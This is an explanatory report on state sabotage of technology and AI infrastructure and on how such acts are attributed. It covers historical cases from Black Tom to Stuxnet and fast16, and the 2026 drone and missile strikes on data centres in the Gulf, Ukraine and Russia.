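# Sabotage of the AI industry and how it is attributed to a foreign state

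## What counts as sabotage of the AI industry, and as attribution to a state?

Sabotage is damage, destruction or disruption meant to weaken an opponent. Saboteurs can target many parts of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, from chip factories to the data centres where AI models run. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act of sabotage and on whose behalf.

Attribution can be quick. When Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in March 2026, in the first weeks of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, it was soon clear who had sent them. Attribution can also take weeks. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 French supermarkets and other food businesses. Similar attacks spread across Europe in early November, and the security company Lupovis told reporters that it strongly suspected a group backed by the Russian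 state, according to Adevărul's *Atac cibernetic asupra frigiderelor supermarketurilor din Europa*. A week later, French officials blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack. The refrigerators had nothing to do with AI, but investigators of an attack on a data centre would face the same questions about who was responsible.

### Sabotage and its neighbours

Sabotage differs from theft and spying in its purpose. A thief who copies a finished AI model leaves the owner with a working model, and a spy usually wants the system he is reading to keep running. The French government distinguishes spying from sabotage in its accusations. The French Foreign Ministry's July 2026 *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* condemned years of spying by a named unit of Russia's Federal Security Service, which had targeted email accounts at the armed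 forces ministry since 2017. The government described the refrigerator attack as the first cyber campaign on French territory "purely for sabotage purposes", as quoted in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Fridges to fighter bases*.

Spying and sabotage can both start with hidden access to a network, and an intruder who gained that access to spy can often use it to cause damage. States sometimes acquire such access in peacetime so that they can disrupt the system in a crisis, a practice analysts call pre-positioning. Until the intruder acts, the defender can only guess whether the purpose is spying or sabotage.

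The line between sabotage and extortion is also blurred. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sorts attacks by purpose, and its *Panorama de la cybermenace 2024* lists spying, extortion and destabilisation. Criminals who lock a company's computers and demand a ransom also stop its work, sometimes for weeks, but under the definition above this is extortion, because they want money and gain nothing from weakening the victim. It becomes sabotage if they are working for a state that wants the stoppage rather than the ransom, though the two may look alike from inside the victim's network.

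Governments also weaken rivals lawfully. The United States has for years restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese AI development. A government that imposes such a ban publishes the rules, acknowledges the ban, and withholds goods rather than damaging them. A supplier who secretly ships faulty chips on a government's orders is committing sabotage. A government can use lawful measures and sabotage at the same time. After the refrigerator attack, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, promised European sanctions and also measures that France would not disclose, according to Boursorama's *Cyberattaque contre des frigos* (2026). Nobody outside the French government can say whether the undisclosed measures include sabotage.

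Open military attack differs from sabotage in the ordinary sense mainly because the attacker does not hide. A state that bombs a factory under its own flag is waging war. The strikes on Amazon's data centres used the weapons of open war against a private company's property, but this report includes them because the owner loses the building either way. Weapons alone are not enough to classify an incident. In September 2026 the British authorities appear to have foiled a drone attack on RAF Fairford, an air base in England from which American bombers flew. Iran has openly threatened to strike American bases in Europe but has not admitted to any of the incidents there, the European Council on Foreign Relations notes. A drone attack that no government admits to is somewhere between an air raid and an act of sabotage, and the victim's choice of label will depend a good deal on how it wants to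 respond.

### What the AI industry consists of

The physical part begins with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design the processors that AI runs on, and a small number of factories make them, with the most advanced factories in Taiwan. These factories rely on specialised machines and chemicals from other countries, so damage in one place can delay firms in distant countries.

The processors go into data centres, large halls in which tens of thousands of them may work on a single task. The biggest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a sizeable city. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling has to be as reliable as the power supply. Networks connect the processors to one another and the building to the outside world.

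Other parts of the industry take up little or no space. Software controls the machines, and much of it is written outside the company that uses it, some by volunteers. Models learn from data such as text, images, computer code and recordings. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that fits on ordinary storage devices. The industry also depends on the few people who have run the largest computations, and they are hard to replace.

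A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which developers build an AI model from data. In the simplest case, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The software measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text an enormous number of times. Because all the processors are working on one model, they have to exchange results continually, and a fault in a few of them can hold up the rest. Developers therefore save copies of the unfinished model at intervals. If the power fails, they lose the work done since the last copy and the time repairs take.

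So a saboteur who interrupts a training run mostly just delays the developer. The loss is worse if the sabotage also destroys equipment that takes months to replace, or if it goes unnoticed and damages the model.

It is hard to define an attack on the AI industry because the industry shares power stations and cables with everyone else, and a commercial data centre may serve banks and ministries as well as AI developers. For the same reason, the target alone is seldom enough to establish what the attacker intended. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, analysts have linked Iranian hackers to a successful attack on a British power plant in the summer of 2026. If that plant had supplied an AI training site, the attack could have stopped a training run without the hackers knowing that one was under way.

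### The questions inside "who did it?"

"Who did it?" sounds like one question and contains at least six:

1. Was the damage deliberate?
2. Which machine or device caused it?
3. Which people were behind that machine or device?
4. To which organisation did they belong?
5. Which government, if any, gave the order?
6. What did that government want to achieve?

Investigators may establish that an incident was deliberate well before they learn who ordered it or why. Suppose that the cooling at a data centre fails one night and a training run stops for three weeks. Engineers find the pumps intact and a record of an intruder's command switching them off, so they know the failure was deliberate, but not where the command came from. After some days they trace it to a rented server in another country, whose owner had no idea what his customer was doing. Payment records eventually lead the police to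 two programmers, but it is unclear who they were working for. Both are employed by a small security firm whose clients include criminals and the intelligence service of a rival state. Investigators can name a government only when an informer hands over a message in which an officer of that service orders the job. They still don't know whether the officer wanted to delay the training run, or was testing whether the access worked and did more harm than he intended. They also don't know whether his superiors knew about the order.

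Investigators sometimes suspect a particular government before they have publicly confirmed that an attack took place. In August 2026, refrigerators failed in at least half a dozen shops on American military bases. Three months later, the Pentagon was still treating the failures as a suspected cyberattack but already considered Iran a suspect, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

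Careful officials make clear which question about responsibility they are answering. France's cyber crisis centre, which brings together the cybersecurity agency and the foreign intelligence service, cited indications that the Revolutionary Guards instigated the October attack and that one of their hacking units, Shahid Kaveh, carried it out, according to Acento's *Francia convoca al embajador iraní por los ciberataques contra sistemas de refrigeración* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office said the attackers had acted "to serve a foreign power", as quoted in CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says* (2026). Attackers can act to serve a state without being under its orders, and whether a state is legally responsible for what others do on its behalf is a separate question with its own tests.

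The aim of an attack is usually the element with the least support, because outsiders tend to infer it from the suspect they already have in mind. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who took Iran to be responsible, told The Irish Times in *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) that the purpose was to sow panic and make Europeans feel the effects of the war. A week or so before the French accusation, when suspicion still fell on Moscow, the director of a Rome think tank had interpreted the same kind of attack as a message that European governments now faced one front in the east and another inside their own borders. Both interpretations are reasonable, but neither is evidence of who was responsible.

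Attributing one attack to a state also does not establish who carried out the next. Barrot blamed Iran for the October attack. Asked the following day about a later attack on a refrigeration contractor for the French blood service, he declined to answer while inquiries continued. The head of the French cybersecurity agency explained that the method was similar, but nothing yet confirmed that the attacker was the same.

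### Proxies, false flags and deniability

States that want to hide their part in an operation mostly do so by making it hard to connect the people who carried it out to the government. One way is to use a proxy, a person or group that acts for a state without being part of its government. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran backs, most likely launched the drone that hit a British base in Cyprus early in the 2026 war, and European governments have long accused Iran of directing criminal gangs against dissidents. Proving that a proxy carried out an attack does not prove that the government directed it. Iran is known to support Hezbollah, but that support alone does not show that Iran ordered the drone attack in Cyprus.

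A front, which people often confuse with a proxy, is a false name for the state's own staff. According to the French report, the hackers of Shahid Kaveh posed as independent vigilantes under names such as "CyberAveng3rs". Once investigators identify the people behind a front, they have traced the operation to the state, because those people work for one of its organs. After identifying a proxy, they still have to connect it to the state.

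A false flag is an operation made to look like someone else's work. Iran has used the term to dismiss some of the incidents in Europe. The claim is hard to refute outright, since an intruder can leave words in a foreign language or borrow another group's tools, and any clue that points conveniently at a known enemy may seem planted. But a forger has to get every detail right, including details he does not know investigators check. A single trace is therefore poor evidence, and several independent ones that agree are much better.

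Claiming somebody else's attack takes far less effort, because it needs no break-in. Two groups of Russian hacktivists (hackers who present themselves as political activists), NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed in early November to have carried out the refrigerator attacks across Europe. Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* reports that researchers doubted the claim, one of them because the hacktivists' earlier attacks had been much smaller, and that the Kremlin called the idea of Russian involvement absurd. Such a claim can still take up days of investigators' time, and it helps the real attacker avoid blame.

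Iran has denied the accusation, as any government can. To have plausible deniability, a state must plan the operation so that its denial remains credible, for instance by working through a proxy or putting no orders in writing. But full secrecy has a drawback for a state that wants to frighten its opponent, because the victim must suspect someone to take the attack as a warning. The French crisis centre found that CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet it associates with Shahid Kaveh, was publicising the refrigerator attack by 13 October, the day after shopkeepers discovered their spoiled food. If the French are right about the outlet, the attackers may have wanted Europeans to guess who they were without being able to prove it.

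### How sure the accusers are

Analysts express doubt on two scales that are easy to confuse. Phrases such as "very likely" describe how probable a conclusion is. A confidence level (low, moderate or high) rates the evidence for it, based on how good the sources are, how well they agree and how much the analyst has had to assume. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might think Iran probably attacked a supermarket but have low confidence in that judgement, because it rests on a single informant or on clues with several possible explanations.

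The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was using the scale of probability when he said that Iran's security apparatus was "almost certainly" behind the threats to RAF Fairford. A New York Times journalist, citing three sources, reported that American agencies had assessed with "low confidence" that Iran was responsible for the French refrigerator attack. "Low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the agencies thought Iran was probably innocent.

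Public attribution, a government's open statement that a named state was responsible, is a political act as well as a finding, so neither scale determines when a government should make one. Governments often keep quiet for diplomatic reasons or to protect their sources. Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the October attack at least two weeks before France said anything, according to three people familiar with the matter. Belgium's cabinet was divided over attribution. The interior minister, Bernard Quintin, said that Iran was "very likely" behind the November attacks on Belgian shops, while the foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, called the information insufficient to hold Iran officially responsible, according to The Times of Israel's *Belgian ministers at odds over Iran's alleged role in refrigerator cyberattacks*. The two statements are compatible, because Quintin was giving a probability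 and Prévot was saying that it did not yet meet the standard for an accusation by the Belgian state. Prévot added that making such an accusation was up to his own ministry.

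## How have states sabotaged rivals' technology, and how did it become known?

France took about a month to accuse Iran of the attack on its supermarket refrigerators. In older cases of sabotage, attribution took from a few hours to more than two decades, and it usually came when someone on the attacker's side talked or left evidence behind.

### Black Tom, 1916

In the summer of 1916 the United States was neutral in the First World War, but its factories were selling shells and explosives to Britain, France and Russia. The British navy kept German merchant ships off the Atlantic, so Germany could not buy American munitions, and its agents in the United States set out to destroy the Allies' supplies before they reached the front. One of the largest stores was Black Tom, a depot on a pier in New York harbour. Soon after two in the morning on 30 July, roughly a thousand tons of munitions exploded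 there, breaking windows across the water in Manhattan and causing about $20 million of damage. At least four people died.

Almost everyone took the Black Tom explosion for an accident at first. Police arrested officials of the railway, the storage company and the barge business that used the pier, according to Elizabeth Nix of the History Channel. The Bureau of Investigation, the FBI's forerunner, also leaned towards an accident. The next day's New York Times reported that investigators agreed foreign plotters were not to blame, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Black Tom Explosion*. An accident was a sensible guess, because badly stored explosives do blow up and a blast of that size leaves little trace of what started it.

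In fact German agents had slipped into the depot after midnight, lit small fires and planted time bombs. Lawyers later proved this before the Mixed Claims Commission, which the United States and Germany set up in 1922 to settle claims for war damage. Because the United States had been neutral in 1916, the American claimants had to prove that the German government or its agents had caused the explosion, as The Twentieth Century's *1939* (2013) explains. Their first attempt failed when the commission decided for Germany on 16 October 1930, according to the State Department's *Petitions for rehearings in the so-called sabotage cases*.

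Then Paul Hilken, who had helped run the German saboteurs from Baltimore, was found to have kept an old copy of *Blue Book* magazine containing a message from another agent, Fred Herrmann, written in lemon juice and coded pinpricks. Herrmann mentioned the attack on the "Jersey City Terminal", meaning Black Tom, and asked for $25,000 towards another. According to *The Explosion and the Testimony*, Hilken had made the writing visible with a hot iron in 1917, and it was still legible in 1930. The American lawyers made it their main exhibit in reopening the case.

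In June 1939 the commission's umpire, the American Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, ruled that Germany had submitted false evidence in the earlier proceedings. He threw that evidence out and held Germany liable for Black Tom and for the destruction of a munitions plant at Kingsland, New Jersey. The Press Association's *Great War Sabotage* described the ruling as probably the first in which an international tribunal had found a major power guilty of fraud. Hitler's government refused to pay the awards, which came to about $50 million, and West Germany made the last payment in 1979.

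The New York Public Library's *New York on the Front Line* (2015) still describes the evidence as "less-than-conclusive". The fraud in the German defence meant that Roberts had to judge the American evidence without the German documents and testimony that had previously outweighed it, but it did not by itself prove sabotage in 1916.

### Norwegian heavy water, 1942–44

The men who attacked the Vemork heavy-water plant in Telemark, Norway, wanted the Germans to know who had sent them. Heavy water is water whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. German physicists needed it for a nuclear reactor, where it slows neutrons enough to keep a chain reaction going. Vemork was the only large producer in Europe, and Germany had controlled it since invading Norway in 1940. The British feared that a German reactor would lead to a German bomb.

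Their first attempt, in November 1942, ended when two gliders carrying British engineers crashed and the Germans killed the survivors. On the night of 27 February 1943, a party of British-trained Norwegians got into the plant, blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, and left without firing a shot. They destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water, several months' output.

They wore British uniforms and left a British submachine gun behind so that the Germans would blame soldiers and spare the people of the valley. The Germans concluded within hours that soldiers were responsible. The gun was planted, but it pointed to the government that had ordered the raid, so an investigator who dismissed every convenient clue as a false flag would have got this case wrong.

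The plant was working again within months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943, killing about twenty Norwegian civilians, and the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn. Eighteen people died, most of them Norwegians.

Germany ended the war without a working reactor, but historians still dispute how much the saboteurs contributed to that. By early 1942, the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and had given up control of the project. Historians know fairly well how much heavy water the Germans lost, but not how much time, because nobody can say how fast the German scientists would have worked with a full supply.

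### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

The largest claimed act of Cold War sabotage may never have happened. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began handing France thousands of documents on the Soviet theft of Western technology, including a list of what Moscow wanted next. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, a National Security Council official, proposed slipping the Soviets technology that would work for a while and then fail, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy*. President Reagan and the head of the CIA approved.

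In 2004 Thomas Reed, who had also worked for the National Security Council, published a memoir claiming that the CIA had doctored the control software for a Soviet gas pipeline so that it would eventually drive the pressure too high. Reed wrote that the pipeline blew up in Siberia in the summer of 1982 with a force of three kilotons, about a fifth of the Hiroshima bomb. The Vindicator's *Book reveals sabotage by CIA* quotes him calling it "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He said that nobody had died and that the CIA had approved publication.

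Reed is the only known first-hand source for the sabotaged explosion, and he described it twenty-two years later. Make Tech Easier's *In 1982 a Soviet pipeline suddenly exploded* points out that the New York Times printed nothing about a great pipeline disaster in the summer of 1982, that former CIA and KGB officials have doubted or denied the story, and that the CIA has never officially confirmed it. Accounts also differ on the date. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, puts the blast around Halloween.

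Other evidence gives better reason to doubt the story. Most versions name the export line to Western Europe as the target, but work on it had barely begun in the summer of 1982. A retired KGB officer from the region told reporters in 2004 that a different pipeline there had exploded that April because of bad construction, and that crews had soon repaired it. Weiss himself, in an account the CIA published in 1996, mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion.

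Some of the sceptics' points are weaker than they look, because the Soviet press did not usually report industrial disasters and an agency that had done such a thing might well never admit it. But the CIA's approval of the memoir is little evidence that the story is true, since its reviewers look for secrets and do not vouch for an author's facts. The satellite images that Reed mentioned would nearly settle whether there was an explosion of that size, but nobody has produced them. Most likely, the CIA did pass faulty goods to the Soviet Union, and the huge explosion either did not happen or had an ordinary cause.

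Reed also wrote that, even without an explosion, once the Soviets realised some of the technology they had stolen was faulty, they had to suspect all of it because they could not tell which items were sound.

### Stuxnet, 2007–10

Stuxnet was a computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment at Natanz by breaking centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin faster than sound. According to Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* (2026), the United States and Israel built it to slow enrichment and allow more time for negotiations. They tested it in the United States in early 2006, President George W. Bush approved the operation, and a Dutch mole installed it at Natanz in the autumn of 2007.

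An early version of Stuxnet closed valves on the centrifuges to raise the pressure inside them, and a later one changed the speed at which they spun. The operators saw readings that looked normal. The designers wanted the machines to fail a few at a time over years, so that the engineers would blame bad parts or bad workmanship. The program went unnoticed for almost three years. A small Belarusian security company identified it in June 2010, only because it had spread beyond Natanz and was making other computers crash.

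Analysts at several companies worked out within months what the code was for, but nothing in it identified who had made it. In June 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had made it. Neither government has formally admitted this. When the podcast Darknet Diaries asked who was behind it, Zetter replied, "Oh, we know. It was the US and Israel." Few specialists would disagree, but their certainty rests a good deal on what officials told reporters. The FBI investigated the leak, and in 2016 James Cartwright, a retired American general, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his conversations with journalists, so the government evidently thought the reports contained real secrets.

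To estimate the damage from Stuxnet, David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used United Nations inspectors' counts. They calculated in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Sanger reported that the Obama administration estimated internally that Stuxnet had delayed the programme by eighteen months to two years. Other experts thought that far too high. In the RUSI Journal in 2013, Ivanka Barzashka used the inspectors' figures to argue that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly destroying it. She also argued that Iran had learned from the discovery of Stuxnet to protect its plants better.

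The two sides partly answer different questions. Barzashka showed that output did not collapse, whereas the officials compared output with what Iran would have produced undisturbed. Their comparison requires assuming how well the programme would otherwise have run, and Iran's centrifuges were an old, fragile design that often broke anyway. About a thousand lost machines is a reasonable figure for the physical damage, though Stuxnet may not have broken all of them. The estimate of a two-year delay comes from people who had reason to think well of the operation. The delay was not permanent, since the United States and Israel later bombed the programme openly.

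### The pagers, 2024

Hezbollah had told its members to carry pagers instead of mobile phones, because Israel could track the phones. On the afternoon of 17 September 2024, thousands of those pagers exploded almost simultaneously across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hezbollah's hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about forty people, including two children, and wounded more than 3,000. The aim was to cripple both Hezbollah's communications and its fighters, in a conflict that had already lasted eleven months.

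Lebanese investigators concluded that somebody had put explosives into the pagers before they reached the country. In the first hours some commentators had suggested that hackers made the batteries overheat, but the injuries were too severe for that. The brand name on the pagers belonged to a company in Taiwan, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. The Hungarian government replied that the Budapest firm was only a trading intermediary and had no factory in Hungary. Unlike the wreckage of Black Tom, the pagers had a sales history, which reporters traced across two continents within days. It led to companies that did little real business, which suggested that an intelligence service was responsible but did not prove which one.

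Few people doubted that Israel was responsible. Hezbollah and the Lebanese government blamed it the same day, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied it. In November the office of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that he had approved the operation. A month later two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, appeared in disguise on American television and described it. They said that Hezbollah had begun buying the doctored radios about ten years earlier, which would mean that the sabotage went undetected for most of a decade.

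### fast16, made in 2005 and understood in 2026

The oldest known program for this kind of sabotage, fast16, dates from 2005 but was the last that researchers understood. In April 2026, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk published their analysis of it for the American security company SentinelOne. The malware changes the results of high-precision calculations without deleting or stopping anything. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026), the two researchers found that it copies itself from machine to machine to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility".

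The name fast16 first became public in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. One of the leaked files listed the name beside a remark to the agency's operators. In an interview on the podcast What's Up with Tech?, the program's discoverer recalled the remark as "nothing to see here, carry on". He found a sample of the program in 2019 on a website where people upload suspicious files, but he and Kamluk took years to work out what it did, and finally succeeded with the help of AI.

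The central finding, that Fast16 sabotages physics simulations, has held up. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examined the part of the malware that does this and called it "very real". About a month after the first report, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware targets LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It gives engineers false results only when they simulate a high-explosive detonation that compresses a material as dense as uranium in a nuclear weapon. Zetter reports that the false results made a working design look like a failed one.

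Other claims about fast16 are less certain. SentinelOne said it predated Stuxnet by at least five years, but measured from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Antiy, a Chinese security company, objected in *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Stuxnet was in use well before then and that preparations for it had begun by 2005. Zetter agrees that fast16 and Stuxnet were roughly contemporary. Antiy praises the technical work in SentinelOne's report but considers its timing part of an American campaign of psychological warfare, a charge it supports mainly by pointing to when the report was published.

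The target was probably Iran. Albright, who also examined the new findings, thinks so because of the dates, the inside knowledge required and the focus on uranium, but says he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, but Albright believes that a smaller effort, based on computer simulation, continued.

Nobody has shown publicly that fast16 spoiled a real calculation, as the Slovenian article *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026) pointed out in April. Symantec's later analysis provides indirect evidence that it did. The malware handles up to ten versions of the targeted software, and its developers appear to have added support for an older version after a newer one. That would make sense if puzzled engineers had gone back to the older version and the attackers had then targeted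 it. The case against the United States is also an inference. The remark in the leaked NSA file suggests that the agency knew fast16 as its own or an ally's, but no official has said so.

If the inferences are right, the engineers had no easy way to discover the error. Iran could not set off a nuclear device to check the simulation's results, and running the simulation again on another computer would have given the same wrong answer, because the malware had spread to that computer too. Albright thinks the engineers would have blamed their design and wasted months trying to fix it. Symantec is less sure that the deception was complete, since an expert might have noticed inconsistent figures.

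The same problem can arise in any industry that relies on computation for results it cannot easily check by other means. The owner of a computer that stops working knows to repair it, but if the computer returns a plausible wrong number, people use that number, and the damage grows with every later decision that depends on it. Once the victim discovers the error, they also have to work out which earlier results were wrong. Zetter writes that Stuxnet went on hurting the Iranian programme in much this way after its exposure, because engineers no longer trusted their own equipment.

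AI developers are more exposed to this than most. They learn how good a model is by running it and measuring the results, and a disappointing model has many innocent explanations, such as poor data or a bad design choice. SentinelOne, quoted in Paganini's *Fast16*, called fast16 a "harbinger for sabotage operations targeting ultra expensive high-precision computing workloads". This is a forecast, and fast16 itself was made for engineering software of the 2000s and will not run on current versions of Windows. Symantec does not know whether a modern equivalent exists.

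### How long attribution took

The delays below run from the act, or the first known version of the malware, to the first public case against a particular state.

| Act | Year | Years until attribution | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Tom explosion | 1916 | 23 | An accomplice's copy of a secret message, and the exposure of false German evidence |
| Raid on the Vemork heavy-water plant | 1943 | 0 (within hours) | British uniforms and a gun left behind on purpose |
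| Siberian pipeline explosion | 1982 | 22 until the claim; still unproven | One former official's memoir |
| fast16 | 2005 | 21; no official confirmation | A leaked NSA file, read together with the code |
| Stuxnet | 2007 | 5 (3 until discovery) | Unnamed officials speaking to the press, after analysis of the code |
| Hezbollah's pagers and radios | 2024 | 0 (blamed the same day; admitted after two months) | The prime minister's confirmation |

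In every row of the table, the evidence that identified a state came at least partly from the attacker's side, through deliberate disclosure, carelessness or a leak. Excellent technical analysis of Stuxnet and fast16 showed what the programs did and narrowed the possible attackers to a few capable states, but it could not establish which one was responsible.

Averaging the delays would be misleading, because six famous cases are not a representative sample. The table leaves out sabotage that the victim still takes for an accident or bad luck. Those missing cases have the longest delays, so the true delays are probably longer than those in the table, by an amount that nobody can calculate. Quiet sabotage is also more likely to be missing, since an explosion at least prompts an inquiry. The same table drawn up at the start of 2026 would have left out fast16.

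## What happened when data centres were bombed in 2026?

Stuxnet and fast16 were designed to cause damage that nobody would notice, but the 2026 attacks on data centres set fire to large buildings during open wars, and there was usually little doubt about who had launched them. It was much harder to establish whether the attackers had meant to hit a particular building, who was using it, and how much the owner had lost.

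### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's computing and storage rental business. The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and the firefighting did further damage, according to Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Soon afterwards, a drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently by hitting something nearby. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls the strikes the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

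Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region (Fortune, 2026), and the UAE sites were still not working normally on 11 March. Cloud companies can protect data by keeping copies in several buildings, but some of Amazon's customers had data only in the buildings that Iran hit. AWS admitted in September that it could not recover data kept only at two of the damaged sites, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

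Identifying Iran as the attacker took no forensic work, because it was firing drones at the same countries in the same days. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge* (2026) blamed Iran on 3 March and gave revenge as the motive in its headline. This did not establish whether Iran had aimed the drones at Amazon. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, judged it "highly likely" that Iran had targeted the UAE sites on purpose. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reasons that Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and that its drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre. This argument is weaker for Bahrain, where the drone seems to have landed beside the building.

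Then Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that they had attacked the centres to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, which made it hard to argue that the two UAE strikes were accidental. The semi-official Fars news agency said that the Guards had also deliberately targeted the Bahrain site, although other reports said that a drone had hit nearby. Iran may have aimed at the building and just missed, or it may have damaged the building while attacking something else and then claimed that the damage was deliberate. In older cases of sabotage, evidence from the attacker's side usually settled who was responsible. An admission is weaker evidence of intention, because a state that wants to frighten its enemies has a reason to present an accident as a success.

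The stated purpose is also odd, because bombing a data centre is not an obvious way to find out who uses it. Iran may just have suspected that the American military used these sites. The military does use AWS, and Fortune reported that it ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. But nobody has shown publicly that it used these three buildings. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps all classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, though he thought the damaged sites might have held contractors' data or other non-operational material. Just Security says that if any armed force did use the Gulf sites, it was probably to run AI programs rather than to store secrets, because the programs respond faster when the computers are close to the fighting.

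### Threats against American companies, and strikes on Iran

On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" (The Intercept, 2026). *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 29 sites on the list in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, owned by Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. The list included offices as well as technical infrastructure (RUSI), so Iran was threatening whole companies, whatever each building was used for.

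The same day, a missile hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. The centre held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the army, and CSIS reports that the strike disrupted soldiers' pay and that online banking stopped working. Georgia Tech says only that American or Israeli forces "apparently" fired the missile. When two allies are bombing the same city, even an open attack can be hard to attribute to one of them unless one claims it. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites Holistic Resilience, a non-profit, as saying that American and Israeli strikes hit at least two data centres in Tehran.

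Iranian state media widened the threat on 31 March, naming Apple, Meta, Intel, Cisco, Dell and others as targets. The next day, a drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, the Financial Times reported. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was also about to open a site in Abu Dhabi as part of Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre programme. Asia Society describes the site as a major specialised AI data centre, due to open in 2026 as the programme's first outside the United States. A successful attack there would damage AI computing directly, whereas most of the people who noticed the damage in March were trying to make payments or order food.

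In late July, Iranian missiles struck at Amazon in Bahrain again. By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The remaining sites were still in danger. On 21 October, the New York Times reported that the American and Israeli militaries had drawn up plans for a short, intensive campaign against Iran after the US midterm elections (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

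### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in late September. On 23 September it destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the web-hosting company MiroHost. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* that only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. Two days later, Russia attacked Kyiv's Solomianskyi district, killing at least three people, and about 100,000 households lost internet access, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). *Drone strikes hit three Yandex data centres in four days* (YAC News, 2026) reports that Russia struck the data centres of eight Ukrainian companies, but YAC News is a small site and no larger outlet has confirmed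 the figure.

Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on five data centres in eleven days. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and services including taxis, payments and cloud computing. The dates below come from an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Some of the information about the effects comes from *The Internet Brief #1* by IPinfo, which regularly checks which internet addresses respond.

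| Date | Place | Company | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo | Yandex | The data centre went dark (IPinfo) |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Badly impaired but not shut down (YAC News) |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | The data centre went dark (IPinfo) |
| 14 October | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank | None on its operations, according to the bank |
| 18 October | St Petersburg area | VKontakte, a social network | About a third of the addresses on one of its two networks fell silent (IPinfo) |

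The Yandex strikes affected far more people than the attack on MiroHost. Drivers lost navigation, shops could not take payments, and some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group that studies digital economies, reports that airport websites and glucose monitors were also affected. Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one of its six large data centres, but Ukraine hit three of them in four days.

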